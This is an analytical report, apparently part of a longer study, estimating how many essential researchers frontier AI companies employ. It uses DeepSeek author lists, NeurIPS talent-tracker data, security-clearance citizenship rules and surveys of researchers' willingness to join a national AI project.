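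Counting papers avoids some of these problems but has its own. A researcher who joined DeepSeek in the spring of 2025 could have contributed to at most two of the seven papers, even if V4 would have failed without that person. The Key Team's count of 31 therefore mainly measures long service, and because of how the team is defined, it can only stay the same or shrink with each new model.

Long service may also reflect seniority. Companies often credit founders, managers and heads of departments on everything their staff produce, and some of those people would be easy to replace in a training run. It is just as possible that a manager who no longer writes code is the only person who remembers why the company gave up on an idea two models ago. An author list doesn't show which of these people are essential. *DeepSeek Before V4* describes a research team with only two levels, Liang and everyone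 else, so job titles would not help much either.

The rules for credit changed from paper to paper as well. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people from its business, compliance, annotation and design teams without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. The second and fourth papers sorted people by function, and the third and fifth by importance. A paper can also include someone who left before it came out, so the fact that V4 lists all 31 does not prove that they were all still employees in April 2026.

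Above all, the lists don't show whether these people could cover for one another. If each of the 31 has unique know-how, a handful of refusals would hurt the company badly, but if they could all do each other's work, the company could lose half of them and still train its next model. The kind of work they do is the best available clue to which case is closer to the truth.

### Roles that are hard to fill

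The people who make the final decisions about a pretraining run are probably the hardest to replace, and according to Interconnects, a company can hardly enlarge that group. Doubling the number of data specialists can double the amount of data they prepare, but adding people to the group choosing the design of one network would mostly prolong the debate.

Liang seems to take a similar view of what is scarce at DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek Before V4*, he believes that people can do high-quality work for at most six to eight hours a day, and that tired people make decisions that waste precious computing power. Most of his staff go home between 6 and 7 p.m., while engineers at several competitors work 70 to 80 hours a week. He would probably have his staff work longer if he thought the company mainly lacked hours of labour.

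Post-training has a similar bottleneck where many separate improvements have to be combined into one model. A company can ease it somewhat by dividing the work. Interconnects gives the example of one team that develops post-training methods while others shape the model's character or prepare the versions that customers use. Large companies often have a separate reasoning team as well. In general, a team can grow wherever its work does not have to be designed jointly with everyone else's.

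That rule covers a large part of a frontier company, including data gathering, testing and most decisions about products. Even on the modelling teams, any solid engineer could do much of the daily work. On Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training project, staff spent their time following recent developments, running small experiments with training methods and, above all, preparing data. Monitoring the chips was "largely an idle activity". A national project could hire for most of these jobs from the wider technology industry.

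Writing training software and working on data fall in between. Engineers who write the training software build tools for the next generation of models, so they have to talk constantly to the researchers planning it. A replacement from another industry might be able to do the programming without knowing what the researchers plan. It is easy to add people to data work, yet Interconnects names a shortage of staff "willing to constantly grind on new data experiments" as the second-biggest bottleneck of Tülu 3, after computing power. The project lacked patient workers more than rare knowledge, and a government could probably overcome that shortage with money.

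Adding too many people can do harm. A large staff creates noise, and managers begin to protect their territory or insist that their own team's work goes into the final model. Interconnects describes organizations that do a great deal of worthwhile research but still fail by "not being able to put it together". Google took a long time to get past this stage, after several reorganizations and muddled launches. Meta still seemed to be in it when Interconnects wrote, despite its talent and resources. Both companies had enough skilled researchers but lacked a small group that could decide what went into the model and be right most of the time. A government that filled its vacancies quickly could have the same problem.

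This picture relies heavily on one practitioner's experience and on conversations that nobody else can check. A reader's comment on the Interconnects essay also makes the good objection that the bottleneck may come from a temporary feature of the technology. If companies learned to train parts of a model separately and join them afterwards, several groups could work in parallel, and the result would depend less on a handful of leaders. The objection doesn't count for much, though, unless frontier companies show that such a model performs as well as one trained as a whole.

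### From DeepSeek to a company with thousands of employees

DeepSeek has about 200 employees and few products, so its core may be smaller than those of its American competitors. If Interconnects is right that core teams stay small while companies grow, the difference is slight, and 31 to 45 people is a fair guess for any frontier company. If the core instead grows in proportion to the research staff, Anthropic's would be about 130 people, since the Key Team made up about a fifth of the researchers and engineers on V3 and Anthropic has an estimated 640 researchers. DeepSeek gave its stricter label for R1 to 9% of contributors, and the same share of Anthropic's researchers would be about 60 people.

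If each of the five largest American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) has 30 to 130 essential people, the total is 150 to 650. That is close to Luan's guess of fewer than 150 leaders and about 500 other valuable contributors. The agreement is partly luck, since the upper figure is based on a share of job openings at one company. But the two methods are independent, and a tenfold difference would have cast doubt on both.

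A national project that merged several companies would not need all of these people. If it merged five companies, it would have five groups able to decide on an architecture and would need only one. However, each group knows its own company's software and clusters best and would need time to learn another's.

The damage from a given number of refusals would then depend mostly on who refused. Suppose that Anthropic's only essential people are 100 of its 640 researchers, and that 300 of its 5,300 employees refuse to work for the government. If the 300 were a random sample of all employees, the company would lose about six of the 100 essential people. If they were a random sample of the researchers, it would lose about 47. If the essential people were the most likely to refuse, it could lose all of them.

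## In which countries do top AI researchers train and work?

China and the United States employ about three-quarters of the researchers who publish at the leading AI conference, and China now employs at least as many as the United States. More than half earned their first degree in China. Few of these researchers have ever helped train a frontier model, so the figures are little help in identifying who could cripple a national project by refusing to work on it. They are more useful for estimating the size of the pool from which each government could recruit replacements.

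### How a talent tracker works

A talent tracker records where a defined sample of researchers studied and where they work. The main series draws its sample from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly meeting that accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute, produced editions on the 2019 and 2022 conferences. It closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the series. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, published by Carnegie in September 2026, covers the 2025 conference.

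The analysts draw a sample from everyone who wrote an accepted paper and look up each person's undergraduate university, graduate school and current employer. They treat the country of the undergraduate degree as the country of origin. To get the shares that newspapers report, they count how many people come from each country and how many work there. They then compare each person's origin with their workplace to measure the flows between countries. A country's retention rate is the percentage of its graduates who still work there, and its net flow is the number of researchers who came from elsewhere minus the number who left.

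The career of Kaiming He, one of the most cited researchers in the field, shows how trackers assign researchers to countries and where the assignment becomes ambiguous. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, describes his path from Tsinghua University in Beijing to a doctorate in Hong Kong, and then to Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. He is now a professor at MIT and also holds a post at Google DeepMind. A tracker would list him as a researcher of Chinese origin who works in the United States. During his years at Microsoft, however, it would have counted him as working in China if it went by his location, but at an American institution if it went by his employer's headquarters. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) used both rules, in different charts.

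The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the undergraduate degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American, and someone who went to college in China counts as Chinese even after becoming an American citizen. The method also treats graduate students as working wherever they study. MacroPolo calculated that expelling all foreign students would cut the number of AI students in its American sample by more than 60%, and the whole American sample by nearly 20%. Students must therefore have made up a little under a third of the people it counted as researchers in the United States in 2019.

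### Shares and flows in 2025

The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, and Carnegie China traced 10,280 of those authors from their first degree to their current employer. The detailed counts are in 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report. "Europe" in the table excludes the United Kingdom.

| | Work there | First degree there, 2025 | First degree there, 2022 | Retention rate, 2025 |
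|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,174 (40.6%) | 57.4% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| United States | 3,514 (34.2%) | 13.3% | 19.8% | 88.7% |
| Europe | 706 (6.9%) | 6.4% | 7.2% | 60.1% |
| South Korea | 487 (4.7%) | 5.7% | 4.8% | 77.2% |

The United Kingdom employed another 312 people in the sample and Singapore 271. India's share by origin fell from 6.2% to 4.0%.

China employs more of the sample's researchers than any other country, even though it loses far more than it gains. In the sample, 1,847 people with a Chinese first degree worked abroad and 118 people with a foreign first degree worked in China, a net loss of 1,729. The United States had 2,300 arrivals and 155 departures, a net gain of 2,145. China still leads because it trains so many people. The sample contains 5,903 researchers with a Chinese first degree and fewer than 1,400 with an American one.

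In these counts, about 97% of the researchers in China took their first degree there. Of the 3,514 in the United States, about 1,210 have an American first degree, 1,250 have a Chinese one, and 1,050 have one from another country. A national project that hired only people with domestic first degrees would exclude about 3% of the conference authors in China, but about two-thirds of those in the United States.

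According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), China has tried to attract foreign researchers over the past two years with a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. The sample includes 118 foreign-trained researchers, which suggests that China's offers had little effect by 2025, though some of the offers were probably too recent to affect that number.

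The Carnegie Endowment also reports that 30 researchers of Chinese origin worked in the United States for every one of American origin who worked in China, down from 46 to one in 2022. This drop is weak evidence of a real change. The 2022 sample had about 464 Chinese graduates working in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to one means that only about ten American graduates worked in China. If the sample had happened to include 15, the ratio would have been 31 to one.

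Nine of the top ten institutions by number of authors are universities. Peking University and Tsinghua come first and second, followed by South Korea's KAIST, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, MIT and Stanford. Google is seventh, ahead of two more Chinese universities and the University of Illinois. In 2022 Google was first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten.

Several of these institutions are close to one another. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined the affiliations on every accepted paper and concluded that three hubs, Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, increasingly shape the research. The ranking of institutions fits this, since its top two are in Beijing, one of the others is in Shanghai, and Stanford and Google are a short drive from San Francisco. But the paper gives no percentage for any city and counts every affiliation of an author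 who has several, so the evidence supports the idea that clusters exist but doesn't show how much of the talent is in them.

### How China caught up

MacroPolo found that in 2019 American institutions employed nearly 60% of the researchers in its sample, compared with 10.6% for China and 10.2% for Europe. China was already the largest source of researchers, since 29% had earned their first degree there, but only 34% of that group worked in China and about 56% in the United States. Of the Chinese graduates who went to graduate school in the United States, 88% stayed there afterwards.

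By 2022 the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%, according to MacroPolo's 2023 edition. Ruihan Huang, one of its lead authors, told MIT Technology Review (*Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool*, 2024) that Chinese universities had greatly expanded their AI programmes, to some 2,000 AI majors, while the country was building an industry to employ the graduates. Where researchers attend graduate school seems to strongly affect where they work. About 80% of those who studied in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who studied in China stayed in China.

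China's retention rate rose from 34% in 2019 to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the latest rise happened because Chinese graduates can more easily find AI jobs at home and because tighter visa rules keep them out of the United States. Both explanations are plausible, but tracker data can't be used to separate them because it records where people went, not where they wanted to go. The difference would matter to an American national project because relaxing the visa rules could bring back people whom those rules had kept out, but would not attract people who prefer a job in Beijing or Hangzhou.

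NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about half, even though their share fell by about a quarter, and the number in China roughly tripled. A government that needed to replace a few hundred people would therefore have more candidates in the United States now than in 2022.

The United States depended on Chinese graduates long before the latest edition. In 2020, MacroPolo calculated that the country would lose 29% of its researchers in the sample if it expelled everyone with a first degree from China. The same calculation on the 2025 counts gives about 36%.

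### Can the editions be compared?

Carnegie China says it kept MacroPolo's method, but it changed the sample's size and how it was collected. The 2019 edition sampled 675 researchers, including the 100 Chinese researchers whose careers the Carnegie Endowment later followed. In a random sample of that size, chance can move a share near 60% by almost four percentage points either way. The 2022 counts imply a sample of about 3,150 people, and the 2025 sample is more than three times that size, so chance error in the 2025 shares is below one percentage point.

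Selection is a greater worry than chance. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the 2025 histories came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. Carnegie China processed the data with AI coding tools, and people checked the results. Occasional software mistakes would mostly cancel out, but the 10,280 people are the 40% of authors whose histories were complete, not a random sample. Someone who never went to graduate school, or who didn't enter an old degree, may be missing.

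The Economist's separate analysis of the same conference found that 51% of the authors in 2025 had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, 凤凰网 reports. The 2019 figure matches MacroPolo's, but the 2025 figure is six points below Carnegie China's 57%. The two studies must have either traced different people or used different definitions of a start in China, because the gap is too large to be sampling error.

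The gap matters because China's lead in employment is only about six points. China and the United States would each employ about 36% of the authors if The Economist's 51% were correct for all authors and used the same definition, and if people of each origin were as likely to work in each country as those in Carnegie China's sample. It is therefore less certain than the headlines suggest that China has overtaken the United States, although it has clearly closed a very large gap since 2019.

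Carnegie China's figures for 2022, the baseline year, differ from those MacroPolo published at the time. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the new baseline for workplaces. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, gives most of the older numbers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published counts.

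| | 2022, as MacroPolo published it | 2022, in Carnegie China's baseline | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work in China | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree in China | 47% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree in the United States | 18% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Chinese first degree, among those working in the United States | 38% | about 32% | about 36% |

The figures for China barely differ between the two baselines, so its 13-point rise as an employer holds on either one. The American decline is 12 points on the new baseline and eight on the old one. In the last row, the Carnegie Endowment reports that the proportion of Chinese graduates among researchers in the United States rose by four points after 2022, but measured from MacroPolo's published figure it fell by about two. The baselines may differ because of the rule for assigning people to a workplace,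 since a count by headquarters puts the Beijing staff of American companies in the American column. Until someone reconciles the two baselines, the safest reading is that the proportion of Chinese graduates has been above 30% since 2022, with no clear trend.

The set of papers may also have changed slightly. NeurIPS (2022) counted 2,905 accepted papers, while MacroPolo used 2,671. NeurIPS (2025) counted 5,290, while Carnegie China used 5,823. The conference has separate tracks for data sets, position papers and other work, and MacroPolo and Carnegie China may have included different tracks.

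MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers two groups of authors, and mixing them up would seriously distort a comparison. It calls its whole sample "top-tier", or roughly the top 20%, and a much smaller group "most elite", or roughly the top 2%. The smaller group appears to consist of the authors chosen to give talks, since the 184 main talks in 2022 amounted to about 1.9% of submissions. The United States employed 65% of the most elite group in 2019 and 57% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of this group with first degrees from the United States fell from 35% to 28%, while the share with first degrees from China rose from 10% to 26%.

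Carnegie China calls everyone in its sample "elite," so its 34% American share and MacroPolo's 57% for "elite" researchers describe different groups. The 23-point gap does not show that the American share fell by that much in three years. A new top group based on NeurIPS talks would also be hard to compare with the old one, because talks have become far rarer. There were only 87 in 2025, or 0.4% of submissions.

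A website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker* adds to the confusion by using the name of MacroPolo's series and calling itself version 3.0, and its figures are best ignored. It claims that 38% of researchers were educated in China and that 72% of those work in the United States, whereas Carnegie China found 57% and 21%, respectively. The site's heading refers to data from three conferences in 2025, but its text describes NeurIPS 2024.

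### Do conference authors know how to build frontier models?

At least nine in ten NeurIPS 2025 authors don't know how to build a frontier model, even by the highest press estimate of how many people do. The conference had 25,677 authors, and the usual estimate is that about 1,000 people worldwide have the know-how. If all 1,000 had published there, they would make up 3.9% of its authors. Luan's 150 leaders would make up 0.6%, and the 2,000 people in the highest press estimate would make up 7.8%.

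The country shares for all authors therefore put almost no limit on where the experts are. If the traced sample is representative, about 8,780 of the 25,677 authors work in the United States. If all 1,000 experts were among them, the American share of the other 24,677 authors would be 31.5%. If none were, it would be 35.6%. The tracker's 34% overall share is compatible with both extremes and anything in between.

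The conference covers much more than training large models. Of the seven winners and runners-up for its main prize in 2025, three papers were explicitly about language models and a fourth was about scaling laws. The others were about image generators, very deep networks for reinforcement learning, and the mathematical theory of how many mistakes a learning algorithm must make. A student can do excellent work on any of these topics with a modest number of chips, without ever seeing a large training run go wrong.

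The people who do have the know-how often have no recent papers, because frontier companies keep their best methods secret and researchers tend to publish less after joining a large technology company. The ranking of institutions reflects this. Between 2022 and 2025, Google dropped from first place to seventh, and Microsoft and Meta left the top ten, while all three were spending heavily on AI. Part of the change comes from the growth of Chinese universities, but these companies are unlikely to have become less important to AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic, which built some of the best models of 2025, were not in the top ten in either year.

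This silence probably makes the tracker understate the American share of frontier expertise. Some Chinese developers still publish openly. A team from Qwen, the group that builds Alibaba's models, led one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025, and the Hoover Institution could study DeepSeek's staff only because the company names them in its papers. If American companies are more secretive, their experts are less likely to appear in the sample than equally skilled experts at Chinese companies.

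The American share of AI talent rises as the definition of talent narrows. On the broadest count, by the research-data company Digital Science, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Among NeurIPS authors the two countries are close. In MacroPolo's edition on 2022, the United States employed 42% of all authors in the sample but 57% of the most selective group. It is reasonable to guess that the American share is higher still among people who have led a frontier training run, since most of the companies that have built leading models are American, but no tracker has sampled those people.

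NeurIPS averages are a poor substitute for data on a company's own staff, since individual companies can evidently be far above or below them. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, hold at least one degree from a Chinese university. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, about 36% hold a Chinese first degree, even though that is a stricter test than holding any Chinese degree. By contrast, 凤凰网 reports a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

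The tracker does measure the supply of people who could learn. An author at NeurIPS can usually write research code, design an experiment and follow the mathematics, and needs experience of large training runs much more than further schooling. Luan's figure of three or four years of training beside experienced colleagues would apply to the most talented of them. If 300 researchers refused to join an American project, they would equal about 3% of the 8,780 conference authors in the country. Even if the project accepted only people with an American first degree, it would have about 3,000 to choose from, though perhaps a third would still be students.

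## What nationalities work at the American companies, and who could be cleared?

Probably between 30% and 65% of the leading AI researchers in the United States are US citizens, and a classified project could normally employ only citizens. The range is wide because it comes from data on the whole field. The companies' own figures were not public in July 2026, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how AI companies should screen foreign employees. Unless refusals were very common, the citizenship rule would keep more people out of a national project than refusals would.

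### What is known about the companies' staff

The most specific figures describe a small group at Meta. When Mark Zuckerberg launched the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reports that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. Eleven star recruits are a poor sample of a company's staff, but half the people on a leaked list of the lab's first members were also from China. Meta's AI teams relied heavily on Chinese researchers before the lab existed, too. New hires heard a joke that they should know two languages, Meta's in-house programming language and Mandarin.

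Meta received about 6,300 H-1B visa approvals in 2025, more than any company except Amazon. These visas let companies hire skilled workers from other countries. Visa holders are not citizens, so this number is more relevant to clearances than the researchers' birthplaces are. But it covers the whole company, and most of these workers have probably never helped train a frontier model.

The evidence on Anthropic comes from an opponent, the Department of Defense. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes a court filing in which the department objected that the company employs "a large number of foreign nationals", many of them from China. The department worried that these employees might have to obey China's National Intelligence Law. It was presenting Anthropic as a security risk, so it had a reason to make the group sound large, and the quoted passage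 gives no number. The department also accepted that other major American companies may have similar risks, though it trusted their security practices more.

A smaller share of OpenAI's staff may have studied in China. The Economist found that 15% of GPT-5's contributors hold a Chinese degree, far below the proportion at Meta's new lab, but this doesn't show how many are citizens of China or any other foreign country.

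### Birthplace, first degree and citizenship

Suppose three researchers work at the same company. Li was born in Shanghai, moved to California at five, became an American citizen and earned a bachelor's degree at Berkeley. Chen was born in Beijing, earned a bachelor's degree there, came to the United States for a doctorate and later became a citizen. Martin was born in Toronto, went to college in Boston and works on a visa. By birthplace, two are Chinese and one is Canadian. A talent tracker that goes by undergraduate degree would count Li and Martin as American and Chen as Chinese. Only Li and Chen could apply for an ordinary clearance, because they are citizens.

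Published figures use all three measures, and news reports often treat them as the same.

| Figure | Group | Characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 11 | Researchers named at the launch of Meta's lab, 2025 | Born in China |
| 38% | Conference authors at American institutions, 2022 | First degree in China |
| 15% | Contributors to GPT-5, 2025 | Any degree from a Chinese university |
| about 70% | Leading AI researchers in the United States, 2023 | Born or educated abroad |
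| 59% | People who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States, 2022 | Not American citizens |

The 38% figure comes from MacroPolo, and Carnegie China's later baseline would lower it to about 32%. Just Security instead applies 38% to all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, wherever they work. Neither figure is for the staff of frontier companies.

Only the last row is about citizenship. It comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House published in January 2025. The report covers American degrees in 154 fields relevant to AI, a broad group that includes mechanical and chemical engineering. Non-citizens earned 59% of the doctorates in these fields in 2022 but only 11% of the bachelor's degrees. The report's summary gives "nearly half" for doctorates, which does not match its detailed figures. These figures give citizenship at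 graduation, and some graduates will since have become citizens or left the country.

The other rows can still help set limits. The 70% figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The remaining 30% were neither born nor educated abroad, so practically all of them must be citizens by birth. At least 30% of leading researchers are therefore citizens.

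NeurIPS data give nearly the same minimum. About 34% of the 2025 authors working in the United States have an American first degree. If 11% of that group are foreigners, as among bachelor's graduates generally, about 30% of the authors are citizens who went to college at home.

The true share of citizens must be higher, because many immigrants have naturalised and some Americans study abroad. If half of the 70% are citizens, the total share is 65%. Half is a guess, and the share at a particular company could fall outside the range. A company that hires mostly new doctoral graduates would have a smaller share of citizens than one whose staff have lived in the country for fifteen years.

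### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Foreign researchers can become citizens, or help with the unclassified part of a project, only if they stay in the country. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers for six years to see how many did. They were everyone in the data behind MacroPolo's first talent tracker who had a first degree from a Chinese university and was studying or working at an American institution in 2019. The data covered the 675 people who wrote 175 papers, picked at random from the 1,428 accepted for NeurIPS 2019.

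Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the same 100 people in 2025, using public sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or were postdocs. More than half of the 41 were at the seven largest technology companies, which include Google and Meta but also Apple and Tesla. The study therefore covers at most a few dozen people who might have worked on frontier models.

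Losing 13 of 100 people in six years works out to a little over 2% a year. With a sample this small, the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. That is consistent with a modest decline from the historical rate of about 90%, but not with the mass departure of established researchers that many people had feared after years of visa delays, travel bans and espionage cases that often collapsed.

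Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so some of the 87 may work in China for American companies. News reports usually describe all 87 as still in the United States.

Reports of researchers moving to China seem to contradict the study. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the example of Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies had recruiting booths at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, hoping to attract Chinese graduates of American universities. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover Institution's finding that China is also regaining researchers who had spent years at American institutions.

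Most of this evidence is compatible with a high proportion of Chinese researchers staying in the United States. If there are several thousand of them and 2% leave each year, dozens will move annually, enough for regular news stories. Looking only at a Chinese company's staff also exaggerates the flow home. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) reports that most of DeepSeek's contributors with American experience had returned to China. But people who stayed in California had little chance of appearing on a DeepSeek paper, so this sample can't show what share of Chinese researchers go home.

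Newer arrivals may behave differently from those who had settled by 2019. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30% return. One student's impression is weak evidence, but Sheehan has also pointed out that researchers no longer have to leave China to work at the forefront of AI. A Princeton student gave the same reason for considering a job at ByteDance.

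A few departures can also matter a great deal. One of the ten people who went back was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, which Sheehan and Zhuang rank among the best open models in the world. Many American startups now build on them. Of the other nine people, one also founded a company, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

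But discontented researchers don't always return to China. A different researcher, also named Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a security threat. He wrote that he strongly disagreed with their statements. His move didn't change the number of researchers in the United States.

### The citizenship rule

Under section 117.10 of the federal security rules (eCFR), companies that do classified work for the American government "must make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require access to classified information. Citizens can sometimes start work on a temporary clearance, normally for up to a year, while officials complete their checks, but non-citizens cannot get one.

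The rule has an exception called a limited access authorization. Officials may grant it in rare circumstances to a non-citizen with unique or unusual skills, if a specific government contract urgently needs those skills and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve the request.

Even then, the authorization covers only specified information and never anything classified Top Secret. It also excludes intelligence information, secure communications systems, nuclear weapons data and most secrets that other governments have shared. The person may see only information that American officials have decided could be released to his or her country of citizenship. A British researcher might therefore qualify for work that a Chinese researcher with the same skills could not do.

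The government can also restrict foreign employees without classifying anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Fortune (2026) describes as Anthropic's newest models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

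The department lifted the order on June 30, after about two weeks of negotiation. The order shows that the government can impose such a ban within a day. It doesn't show how well a company can develop models without its foreign staff, because it lasted only eighteen days and applied to only two models. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all American companies, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

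Under American export rules, which are older than the AI industry, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. Companies can use licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. An employer has to apply for a separate licence for each one and keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides.

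### How many people would be left

The staff available to a classified project can be written as a product:

available staff = pool × eligible share × willing share

The pool is everyone with the necessary expertise. The eligible share is the proportion who could get a clearance, and the willing share is the proportion of eligible people who would agree to join. If the pool is 1,000 people, 50% are eligible and 80% of those are willing, then 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400 people remain. All three numbers are illustrative, and 1,000 is too high for the American companies because it is close to the usual estimate for the whole world.

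In this example the citizenship rule excludes 500 people, and 100 of the remaining 500 refuse, which leaves 400. Persuading everyone who refuses would raise that to 500. Dropping the citizenship rule would raise it to 800 if the same share of people refused, so it would add four times as many people.

| | 50% willing | 80% willing | 90% willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% eligible | 150 | 240 | 270 |
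| 50% eligible | 250 | 400 | 450 |
| 65% eligible | 325 | 520 | 585 |

Refusals would exclude more people than the citizenship rule only if the willing share were smaller than the eligible share. That is true in one cell of the table, where 65% are eligible and 50% are willing. Citizenship is only the minimum requirement for a clearance, and some citizens would fail the rest of the process, which would lower the eligible share further.

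The number of people who publicly refuse could overstate the project's loss. If non-citizens in the example are as unwilling as citizens, 200 of the 1,000 people might sign a letter of refusal, but the project would lose only 100, because the other 100 could not have joined the classified work anyway. A survey of a whole company could mislead the government for the same reason. If 90% of citizens and 70% of non-citizens were willing, the survey would still show that 80% were willing, but the project would have 450 people instead of 400.

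If the same shares applied to Luan's 150 leaders, 60 would remain. The actual number could easily be higher or lower, because the group is small and citizens may be more or less common among leaders than among other researchers. Meta's 11 named recruits were all immigrants. If none had naturalised, a classified project that took over the lab could not have given any of them an ordinary clearance.

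### Ways around the rule

Naturalised citizens are already part of the eligible share, since the government accepts a naturalisation certificate as proof of citizenship. Other immigrants could become eligible later, but most would need years, because American law generally requires five years of permanent residence before a person can apply for citizenship. Many researchers have trouble getting permanent residence in the first place. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates in the United States had immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. Congress could shorten the wait for people the project needed, though some might not want to give up their present citizenship.

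Exceptions would be faster. A person who has led a frontier training run plausibly has the "unique or unusual skills" that the rule requires. If many citizens refused to join, the case for admitting foreigners would be stronger, because the government could more easily argue that no citizen was available. The main difficulty is that the exceptions are limited. A project that classified its core methods as Top Secret could not use exceptions at all. A project with a lower classification might use them to admit Canadian or British researchers, but hardly ever Chinese citizens, because officials who want to stay ahead of China are unlikely to approve releasing the project's methods to China.

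A determined government could change the restrictions. The rule for contractors is a regulation, and a later president can amend *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which governs access to classified information more generally and has a section on non-citizens. Officials also decide how much of a project to classify. But relaxing these rules would weaken protection against foreign spies, which is one of the main arguments for a national project.

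The most practical answer may be to leave much of the work unclassified. Just Security recommends that private companies give most employees only basic screening and reserve the strictest checks for the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. A national project could adopt a similar system, in which non-citizens collect ordinary data, write general software, design tests and try out ideas on small models, while cleared colleagues handle the largest runs.

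In the example, 400 of the 500 excluded people would be willing to help. If half of them found suitable unclassified work, and each contributed half as much as they would on the classified side, they would add the equivalent of 100 full contributors. That would raise the project's effective research labour from 400 people to 500, the same increase as if every eligible citizen agreed to join.

This arrangement would work better for contributors than for leaders. Whoever decides what goes into a model needs to know the results of earlier large runs. A researcher without access to those results could suggest a better architecture, but someone with a clearance would have to decide whether to use it.

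## How many researchers would refuse?

Probably between 2% and 30% of the researchers at American frontier companies would refuse to work on a national project if the government left their pay and workplace mostly unchanged. Nobody has measured the figure, and the nearest evidence comes from surveys about military work, open letters, one mass threat to resign and a few actual resignations. A handful of resignations may be better evidence than a thousand signatures or survey answers, because quitting can cost a person millions of dollars in stock.

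### Surveys about military work

The available surveys measure how people feel about defence work, not whether they would join a secret government project. The two main American ones are also older than ChatGPT. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% felt positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative. CSET also found that stronger commitments to safety and privacy, or a defensive purpose, made about 40% of them more willing.

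The research organisation RAND surveyed engineers in Silicon Valley, engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. The survey, whose findings are reposted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, found little opposition to the US Department of Defense's basic mission, but about a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares this survey with another and puts both response rates near 1%. People with strong opinions either way may have been the most likely to answer, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

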